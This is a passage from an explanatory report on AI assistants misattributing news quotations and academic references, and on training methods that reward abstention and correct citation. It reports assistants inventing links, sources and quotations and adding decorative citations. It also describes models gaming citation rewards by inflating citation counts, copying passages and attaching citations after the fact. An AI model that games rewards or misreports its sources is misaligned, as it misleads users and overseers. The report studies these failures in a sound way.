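| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

Across the three models, two-stage lookup raised the share of completely correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of details that had been right, compared with 4.8% for single-stage lookup. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision. But their published two-stage algorithm takes the address or DOI from the benchmark's data on the paper, whereas in the single-stage version the model had to find it. Part of the advantage may therefore come from starting with the right identifier, which an ordinary user might not have.

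Lookup was much better at correcting a few wrong details than at fixing references that had been confused with another work. After two-stage lookup, 57.9% of references with only one or two errors were completely correct, compared with only two of the 14 references in which at least three details came from another work. The databases also had gaps. In the single-stage test, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, rising to 14.7% for recent papers.

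In both versions the model still wrote the final reference, so it could omit or change what the database supplied. Direct export, as in Szeider's test, avoids this step. It produced perfect references for 82.7% of papers. That figure isn't directly comparable with 78.3% because Szeider used different papers and vaguer descriptions.

The study also shows that commercial interfaces reveal little about the origin of an answer. All three companies' interfaces returned the web addresses that a search had found, and OpenAI's and Google's also returned the search queries. None recorded whether the model had copied a particular detail from a page or produced it from memory after searching, so the links don't guarantee that any words or details came from the linked pages.

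### Errors that exact copying does not prevent

A verbatim quotation can mislead when taken out of context. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that there may be no text to quote for a true answer, since few pages state that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow. A system that must support every answer with a quotation can therefore favour a false claim over a true one that nobody has written down. A model can also quote one study accurately and omit several that failed to replicate it.

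A model could also credit a quotation to the wrong speaker. Suppose an article quotes a minister who defends a new tax and then an economist who calls it reckless. A model could copy the economist's words exactly, credit them to the minister and link to the right paragraph. Checks on the wording and location would succeed, but the attribution would be false. Software could prevent this in a parliamentary record by storing each speaker's name with the words and inserting both together. This is harder with news articles, which may identify a speaker only as "she" or name her several sentences away from the quotation. A person or another model must first work out who said what, and any mistake would be repeated each time the passage is quoted.

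The stored document may itself be false. GopherCite treated whatever Google returned as trustworthy, and assistants that search the open web face the same risk. In the Poilievre case, the reporter's tool returned what looked like a transcript. If a quotation system had indexed such a text, constrained decoding would have reproduced any invented words exactly and attached a location to them. Developers can limit a system to trusted sources, but Menick and colleagues note that no list of such sources would cover every claim and that even Wikipedia contains errors. A newspaper that searches only its own archive has more control over what it stores, but the archive will still contain any false quotation the paper printed and never corrected.

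## Misattributed news in assistants that search the web, 2024 to 2026

Most people use assistants that don't restrict quotations to stored text. These assistants can reword a quotation or credit it to the wrong outlet even when they search the web. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in late 2024, promising "links to relevant web sources". Researchers and news organisations soon checked whether those links and credits were right.

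### Finding the source of a quotation

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, took ten quotations from each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT search where they came from. It used only quotations for which Google or Bing listed the original article among the first three results. According to CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the 200 quotations. It expressed doubt or admitted that it couldn't find the article only seven times. (CJR is the Columbia Journalism Review, the centre's partner.)

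Forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked ChatGPT's search crawler, which collects web pages for it. Blocking can't explain most of the errors, because even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it was also at least partly wrong about 113 of the other 160.

More than a third of the answers contained a false citation. For example, ChatGPT credited a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to a Time magazine article published ten days before the letter. When the researchers asked about the same Washington Post quotation twice, ChatGPT first credited The New York Times, with the wrong date and no link, and then gave the right article with a working link.

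In February 2025 the Tow Center ran a larger test on eight tools: ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, the free and paid versions of Perplexity, and two versions of Grok. The researchers again took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and gave each excerpt to all eight tools, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, then checked by hand whether the tool had found the right article, publisher and address.

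The AI search tools tested for CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) were asked to identify news articles from excerpts, and they answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

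Copilot was the only tool that declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers where the free versions declined.

OpenAI called the first test "atypical", and the Tow Center acknowledged that the second might not reflect how people normally use these tools. Few users paste in a paragraph and ask who published it. The task also suits ordinary search engines better than chatbots, because search engines are good at matching exact wording. The 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an assistant names the wrong source when someone asks about the news. It is better evidence on whether tools admit that they can't find an excerpt, which they can always do. The researchers also tested each excerpt only once on each tool, and the Washington Post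 example suggests that a second run would have produced different answers.

### Copies, blocked pages and licensing deals

Sites such as Yahoo News republish many news articles under agreements with the original outlet, and other sites copy them without permission. ChatGPT credited a New York Times article about an endangered whale to a website called DMS Retail, which had plagiarised all of it. The Times, which was suing OpenAI, had blocked all of the company's crawlers. When a publisher blocks a crawler, the assistant may find only a copy and credit the site that posted it.

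Publishers that allowed access had similar problems. ChatGPT cited Government Technology for an MIT Technology Review article that the site had republished. Mat Honan, the editor in chief of MIT Technology Review, told CJR that such a credit might be technically correct but was not what a publisher wanted. The harm is smaller than with a plagiarised copy, since a republished article usually names its original outlet, but a reader who never opens the link will still connect the reporting with the wrong outlet.

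Blocking crawlers also failed to keep articles out of answers. In the 2025 test, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler. The test could not show whether it did so by finding copies of the articles, by finding other pages that discussed them, or by ignoring the blocks.

Several of the publishers had licensing deals that gave AI companies access to their articles. The results for them were mixed:

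- **Time**, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, though neither company's tools got all ten excerpts right.
- **The San Francisco Chronicle**'s owner had a deal with OpenAI. ChatGPT identified one of ten excerpts and gave no link for it.
- **The Texas Tribune** had a deal with Perplexity. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of ten excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one.

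Ten excerpts are enough to show that a deal didn't guarantee correct credit, but too few to show whether a deal improves accuracy. Time's chief operating officer told CJR that the companies had not promised complete accuracy.

### Links to pages that do not exist

In the Tow Center test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers cited a web address that led to an error page, and more than half of Gemini's answers had broken or invented links. The Tow Center counted broken and invented addresses together. Grok 3 sometimes named the right article but gave a false address for it, which suggests that it generated the address instead of copying one from a search result.

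Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, found invented links to its own site in answers from several assistants. The broadcaster worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on divisive subjects, a fear The Guardian had also voiced in 2023.

Gemini once cited a news outlet that did not exist. In September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, asked seven AI tools each day for Quebec's five most important news stories, with a link to an article for each. Gemini credited a story about a school bus drivers' strike to a site whose French name means "fictional example". There was no strike, and the buses were off the road because of a technical fault. The site's name resembles the placeholder addresses that programmers use in sample text, so the model may have used it as a placeholder for a source.

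In 2026, Rao and colleagues reported a range of 3% to 13%, far below Grok 3's rate. The difference isn't evidence of improvement, because they excluded expired addresses and studied different models and a different task. They contrast their result with earlier work that found almost no invented references from Elicit, a tool that retrieves research papers.

### Altered and invented quotations

The Tow Center supplied the quotations itself, so its tests couldn't show whether an assistant would quote accurately. The BBC examined this in a study published in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible, as Nieman Lab reported. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject then reviewed 362 answers. The main results have three different denominators, which The Hill's *‘Significant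 inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* sets out:

- 51% of all answers had a significant problem of some kind.
- 19% of answers that cited BBC content introduced a factual error.
- 13% of quotations credited to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

The last figure combines altered quotations with invented ones. It could also include genuine quotations from a different article.

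In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, in 14 languages. They evaluated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem with the quotations, such as changed wording or the wrong speaker, in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation.

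The 12% is a share of answers, whereas the BBC's earlier 13% was a share of quotations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 12% also leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor. Another 28% of answers with quotations had minor problems, according to the study's published counts, which brings the total to 40%. Some of the minor problems may have been small changes in wording.

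In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed most of the words in a quotation from the union leader Sharon Graham, though the meaning stayed close. The BBC had quoted her as saying that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted her as warning of "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It also credited the union and the city council with quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

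Apple's notification summaries produced false headlines without searching the web. In late 2024 Apple's phones began using AI to condense several notifications into one short text. In December a summary of BBC notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. A later summary stated that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, though he had not yet played the final.

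The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple withdrew the summaries for news apps. Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* called the system "dangerously unreliable". Better search would not have helped, because the phone had received the right text from the right source. The model changed the meaning as it shortened the text, and Apple's software displayed the result under the BBC's name.

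### Sourcing errors and factual errors

The EBU study graded sourcing separately from accuracy. It found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. These figures overlap because an answer could have several problems.

This table compares the assistants using the published counts. Factual errors exclude problems with quotations, and the last column is a share of only the answers that contained a quotation.

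| Significant problems | Factual errors | Sourcing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 11% |

Gemini had the fewest factual errors but by far the most sourcing problems. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

The sourcing problems included missing links as well as false attributions, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page. The journalists also noted that 54% of Gemini's answers made incorrect or unverifiable claims about their sources. No other assistant did so in more than 4% of its answers. In one answer, Gemini presented its explanation of the Los Angeles fires as "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to the Canadian broadcaster. CBC's journalists couldn't find the statements in their own coverage,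 except in interviews with experts.

Gemini may have been responding to the wording of the questions. Each one began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini named the requested outlet without using its sources. People who don't name an outlet may see this kind of misattribution less often. Volokh's request for newspaper quotations and Schwartz's requests for case law had a similar effect on ChatGPT in 2023, when it could not search the web.

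Some answers attributed positions to broadcasters that had not taken them. Gemini listed Sweden's SVT among the "critics" who argued that Viktor Orbán had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. It also credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia, when VRT had been quoting a financial economist. Perplexity found nothing in the coverage of Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but concluded that according to GPB he had not.

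These credits matter because readers rely on them. CJR reported that participants in a Northwestern University study looked for names such as CNN among an assistant's citations and often didn't click on them. In BBC research that the EBU study cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

The broadcasters have an interest in these results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and their own journalists judged whether the assistants had treated it fairly. The organisers reduced this problem by hiding which assistant had written each answer and by checking the significant problems that journalists reported. The share of answers with a significant problem still ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters' sets of answers. Differences in language and local news coverage may explain some of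 this range, but some journalists may also have been stricter than others. Strictness can vary more when journalists judge context than when they compare a quotation with the cited page.

### Changes since the first tests

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results allow a rough comparison. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one.

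The two rounds differed in ways that could have made the results better or worse. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. It also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer of them covered fast-moving stories, which assistants tend to handle badly. The second round had only 237 answers.

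The assistants also refused fewer questions. Across all the broadcasters, they refused 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Some of the earlier refusals were unhelpful, since Gemini turned down questions about politics that it could have answered. But an assistant that answers nearly every question needs to detect when its sources are inadequate, and the sourcing results suggest that these assistants often failed to do so.

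These rates date from mid-2025 and are now old. OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT by October 2025. Yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which reports the EBU's July 2026 appeal for regulation, still gives the same figures.

The studies from 2026 measure other things. In the most detailed, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about each day's BBC stories from 9 to 22 February. Each question had five options. Four chatbots scored above 90%, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest at 95.6%. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

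This is strong evidence that search had become good at finding recent facts. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because a chatbot can choose the right answer and cite an irrelevant page, as Suzgun and colleagues point out. The BBC is also unusually easy to find on the web, so results for smaller outlets would probably be worse.

The chatbots' accuracy fell to between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle falsehood, and the worst of them accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Someone who misremembers which politician made a remark could therefore get an answer that confirms the mistake, although the researchers altered facts in general and did not focus on speakers.

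Two other tests in 2026 covered sourcing only in part. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Because that figure combines all three, it doesn't show how often a source was false. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the answers were mostly accurate but the attribution was inconsistent. Because Full Fact isn't a news outlet defending its own articles, its finding usefully supports the broadcasters' complaint, though not their percentages.

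### Where the errors arise

An assistant decides whether to search, finds a suitable page, writes an answer and credits a source. A false attribution can start at any of these steps.

**The assistant doesn't search.** In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Two days later the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT probably hadn't searched the first time. Searching takes time and computing power, and software decides which questions need it. Perplexity also denied the capture and falsely claimed that no "credible reporting or official records" supported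 it.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the chatbots' errors to finding the wrong page or no relevant page. When the chatbots found the right page, they almost always answered correctly. Their accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Their answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details. A chatbot that finds a copy of an article instead of the original has also found the wrong page, but the copy may contain the right words, so that only the credit is wrong.

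ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". According to the broadcaster's evaluator, his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT seems to have extended the quotation marks to include the reporters' words "trade war". In another case, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

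A model can write an answer from memory and then add links that look relevant. Finland's Yle described many of the links it checked as "ceremonial citations", which suggested thorough research but didn't support the claims. Perplexity listed nine VRT pages under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The others included an article on a mumps outbreak in 2012. An experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which software attached passages to finished answers, showed how poorly such links can fit.

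The audits differ in which of these failures they can identify.

| Failure | Tow Center excerpt tests | BBC and EBU studies |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Can't identify it | Can't identify it |
| Right page missing | See a wrong answer or a refusal, but not the cause | See some false claims that an outlet had no coverage |
| Copy cited | Identify it from the link | Didn't count it separately |
| Invented address | Count it together with broken links | Give examples but no separate count |
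| Altered or invented quotation | Can't test it | Identify it by comparison with the cited page |
| Source added afterwards | Can't identify it | See only that the source doesn't support the claim |

When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among five answers would give 20%, so the chatbots could work out many answers about that day's news without reading any of it. A correct answer with a link to the correct article therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from the article.

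To find out, a researcher could remove the cited page and see whether the answer changes, much as Chuang and colleagues did with sentences. This requires control over which pages the model receives. The Tow Center and the broadcasters had only finished answers, in which misreading an article can look the same as linking to one the model didn't use.

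## Training models to withhold sources they do not know

The assistants in the EBU study rarely abstained, although their sources often failed to support their answers. Whether a model learns to abstain depends largely on how developers score its answers, both in training and in the tests they use to compare models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this with a school exam on which a wrong answer gets the same score as a blank. A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. If two models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher and make more false statements.

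Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. Language models also grade some of the other tests and occasionally give a point to a confident wrong answer. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

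The researchers published a version of this argument in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper shows what the scoring rewards, but not how strongly the scoring affects commercial developers' training. Training experiments provide better evidence of that effect.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and scoring answers as follows:

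- A right answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*, so a model gains from answering only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

Suppose a model is 40% sure of an article's title and the threshold is 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Guessing earns an average of 0.4 points under the usual rule, but under the new one it earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3, a loss of 1.4. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

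| Confidence in the title | Usual rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some exams already penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state how confident a model should be before answering, because a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to have the right degree of caution. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring method, since a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

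A model told to be cautious can still give false answers if its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model may be sure of some parts of a reference and unsure of others. Suppose it is 95% sure of a title, 90% sure of the authors and 60% sure of the page range. If these probabilities are independent, it is only about 51% sure of the whole reference. With a confidence threshold of 75%, it should not give the full reference, but it could still give the title and authors without the pages. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled titles much better than page numbers, so partial answers could often be useful. To encourage them, a test would have to score each detail separately.

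### Invented references at each stage of post-training

Naboulsi measured how invented citations changed during post-training by comparing saved versions of three open models. The versions came from four stages:

1. The base model had only been through pretraining.
2. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate sample answers.
3. Preference training taught it to favour the better of two answers.
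4. The final release had, in most cases, also been through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores.

For questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. When Naboulsi added three more models, the increase was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, and the last training stage added almost nothing.

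The base version of OLMo 2 cited a source in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release, so the base models' low rate doesn't show that they were withholding sources they did not know. Post-training evidently taught these models to cite sources without teaching them well enough when not to.

The models also gave fewer citations when told in the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across all the original versions, 32% of answers contained a citation with this instruction, compared with 68% without it. The models could therefore hold back citations, but this comparison doesn't show how many of the withheld citations would have been real.

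### Fine-tuning on examples of declining

Developers can include examples of declining to answer in the sample responses that a model is trained to imitate. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version of this method called R-Tuning. They had a model answer each training question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they treated the fact as unknown to the model and replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

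Training a model to state facts it hasn't learned can encourage it to guess. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on correct answers only, its wrong answers on four sets of factual questions rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. With R-Tuning, which replaces answers the model doesn't know with an admission that it doesn't know, wrong answers fell to 33.5%, but right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%.

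After R-Tuning, the model also declined questions it could answer. On a test of school maths problems, the original model got 83.0% right, while the R-Tuned model declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from examples transfers poorly to new subjects, and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

A developer could apply the same method to references by repeatedly asking a model who wrote a paper. But Wei and colleagues tested only general factual questions, so their results don't show how well R-Tuning would prevent invented sources.

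### Preference training on factuality

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. They generated eight answers to each prompt and scored each by the share of its claims that matched web documents. They then paired answers with very different scores but similar lengths, so the model couldn't learn simply to write less.

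The share of wrong claims in the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%. Fine-tuning it on only the best of the eight answers lowered the share only to 60.9%. Chen and colleagues note that the original model had written all the training answers, so even the preferred ones contained errors. These figures cover factual claims in general, with no separate count of false attributions.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

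Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from answers it generates during training, so the examples change as its knowledge does. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, assigns a reward of +1 to a correct answer, 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to a wrong answer. The model generates several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

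Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. In a group of three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average is −0.75. Abstention scores above that average, so training makes it more probable. In a group of two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.25, so training makes abstention less probable. The same reward can thus teach a model to decline questions it keeps getting wrong and to attempt those it can often answer. If the reward treats "I don't know" as wrong, all four answers in the first group score −1 and the model learns nothing from them.

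Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from one factual benchmark and tested them on that benchmark and three others. This table gives Llama's average results. The last three columns show its results when it also received retrieved documents.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Declined, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
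| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the reward scored answers only as right or wrong, the model stopped declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. TruthRL reduced wrong answers by more than half, and the model still attempted nearly all maths problems, declining 2.7% and getting 84.6% right.

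TruthRL's rewards also imply a confidence threshold. If abstaining earns *r* and an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 50% when *r* is 0. Wei and colleagues tried two other values of *r* on CRAG, their training benchmark, with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstention | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
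|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided many wrong answers while losing few right ones. Raising it to +0.5 cut wrong answers by a further 3.6 percentage points but right answers by 6.1. This makes sense because a model should be right more often than wrong when it is between 50% and 75% confident. Losing those answers may not be worthwhile for trivia, but it may be for legal citations, where a single invented case can lead to a fine.

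*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Like TruthRL, it measured general factual error.

### Rewards based on retrieved documents

TruthRL needs questions with known answers, but a request for a long biography or explanation has no single correct answer to check against. Chen and colleagues therefore developed a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. For each training prompt, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, software selected the passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the answer contradicted them. An answer earned 1 if the checker found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earned 1 because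 it didn't contradict any of the passages.

For Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a much larger drop than with preference training. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly because the model made fewer wrong claims. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

After training, the model's wrong answers on short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. It declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so training had not erased the facts it withheld.

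Such a reward penalises contradictions, but an invented article may contradict nothing. When ChatGPT cited an invented Washington Post article about Jonathan Turley, probably nobody had yet written online that the article didn't exist. A checker looking only for contradictions could have accepted the citation, although it might have rejected the answer for placing Turley at the wrong university. Chen and colleagues measured general factual error and did not test references separately.

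A reward for references would instead have to count a reference as a failure when a search finds no record of it. This would also penalise references to some real works, because databases and search engines have gaps.

### Rewards for citations

Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 reward citations directly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes models that search for papers and write peer reviews or replies to those reviews. Software compares each reference with the search log. If any reference doesn't match a retrieved paper's title and identifier, the whole output receives a penalty of −1.

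*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage originally cited. The model must choose from papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent one, and it earns a reward only if its choice matches the original author's. Because authors sometimes cite the wrong paper, the model can be rewarded for a wrong choice.

Long answers need a more complicated reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) bases its reward on the share of citation labels that lead to a stored passage and on whether another model judges that the passages support the claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights the quality of the cited evidence at 0.6 and the structure of the citations at 0.4, so an answer with perfectly structured citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4.

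Models can exploit citation rewards in several ways.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that earned rewards for producing citations. Citations per answer rose about tenfold. In one evaluation, the trained model produced 12 case names, all of which passed a format check. One was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The result shows that the format check was inadequate, but nobody had yet checked the names against a case database, so the number of invented cases was unknown.

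If a reward checks only whether the citations include the right evidence, a model can earn it by citing everything. *RSAT* (2026), a method for answering questions about tables, includes a penalty for citing too many cells. A model could avoid the penalty in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* by citing fewer papers or by citing retrieved papers that are irrelevant.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of words copied from the passages also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The model's score on a test for expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model refused 64.5% of the questions.

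Their solution scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. They tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The error rate measures unsupported claims rather than invented sources, since the passages were real.

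A search agent can earn a reward for a correct answer even if it wrote the answer from memory and added a citation afterwards. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three agents, all trained to give correct answers, with the models they started from. On four sets of questions, none of the agents added citations afterwards measurably less often than its starting model, and one did so more often on one set. The agents' rewards did not depend on whether a sentence came from the passage it cited.

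Rewarding a model for supported claims can reduce unsupported ones. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a medical model trained this way left 4.7% of its claims without a supporting citation, compared with 17.7% to 20.5% for three other models with ordinary retrieval. Rewarding only correct final answers produced the highest rates. *MedAgent-R1* counts a claim as "fabricated" if its citation is missing or doesn't support it, so the figures don't measure invented sources.

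None of the rewards described here tests whether a quotation is verbatim. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents to decline when appropriate, and its instructions for judging citations state that exact wording isn't required. That is reasonable for judging evidence, but it would let an altered quotation pass. Software could easily reward exact wording by comparing each quotation with its source. Pham and colleagues had to discourage copying, but under this reward it would be desirable inside quotation marks. A model could still earn the reward by quoting irrelevant passages.

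### Developers' written guidance

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic has written a constitution for its general-purpose Claude models, but some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the core of the company's guidance is a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

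A request for sources can conflict with a rule against inventing them. If someone asks for at least two citations and the model has learned only one, it can't meet the request without inventing another. The rule must therefore take priority over the request. In Naboulsi's experiments, post-trained models behaved as if the request took priority: asking for two citations roughly doubled the share of answers with an invented one.

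A written rule doesn't show how often a model follows it. To show that, a developer would need to report how often the model invents references when people ask for them, and how often it declines to cite works it could have cited correctly. The second figure is needed because a model that always declined would never invent a reference.

### The cost in useful answers

The main objection to abstention is that people will find a cautious model less useful. R-Tuning's results on maths show that this can happen. The loss was much smaller with reinforcement learning. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL reduced Llama's right answers by only 1.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 32.6 points. With the binary retrieval-augmented reward, Qwen3-8B's right answers on short questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from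 54.7 to 53.9, according to Chen and colleagues.

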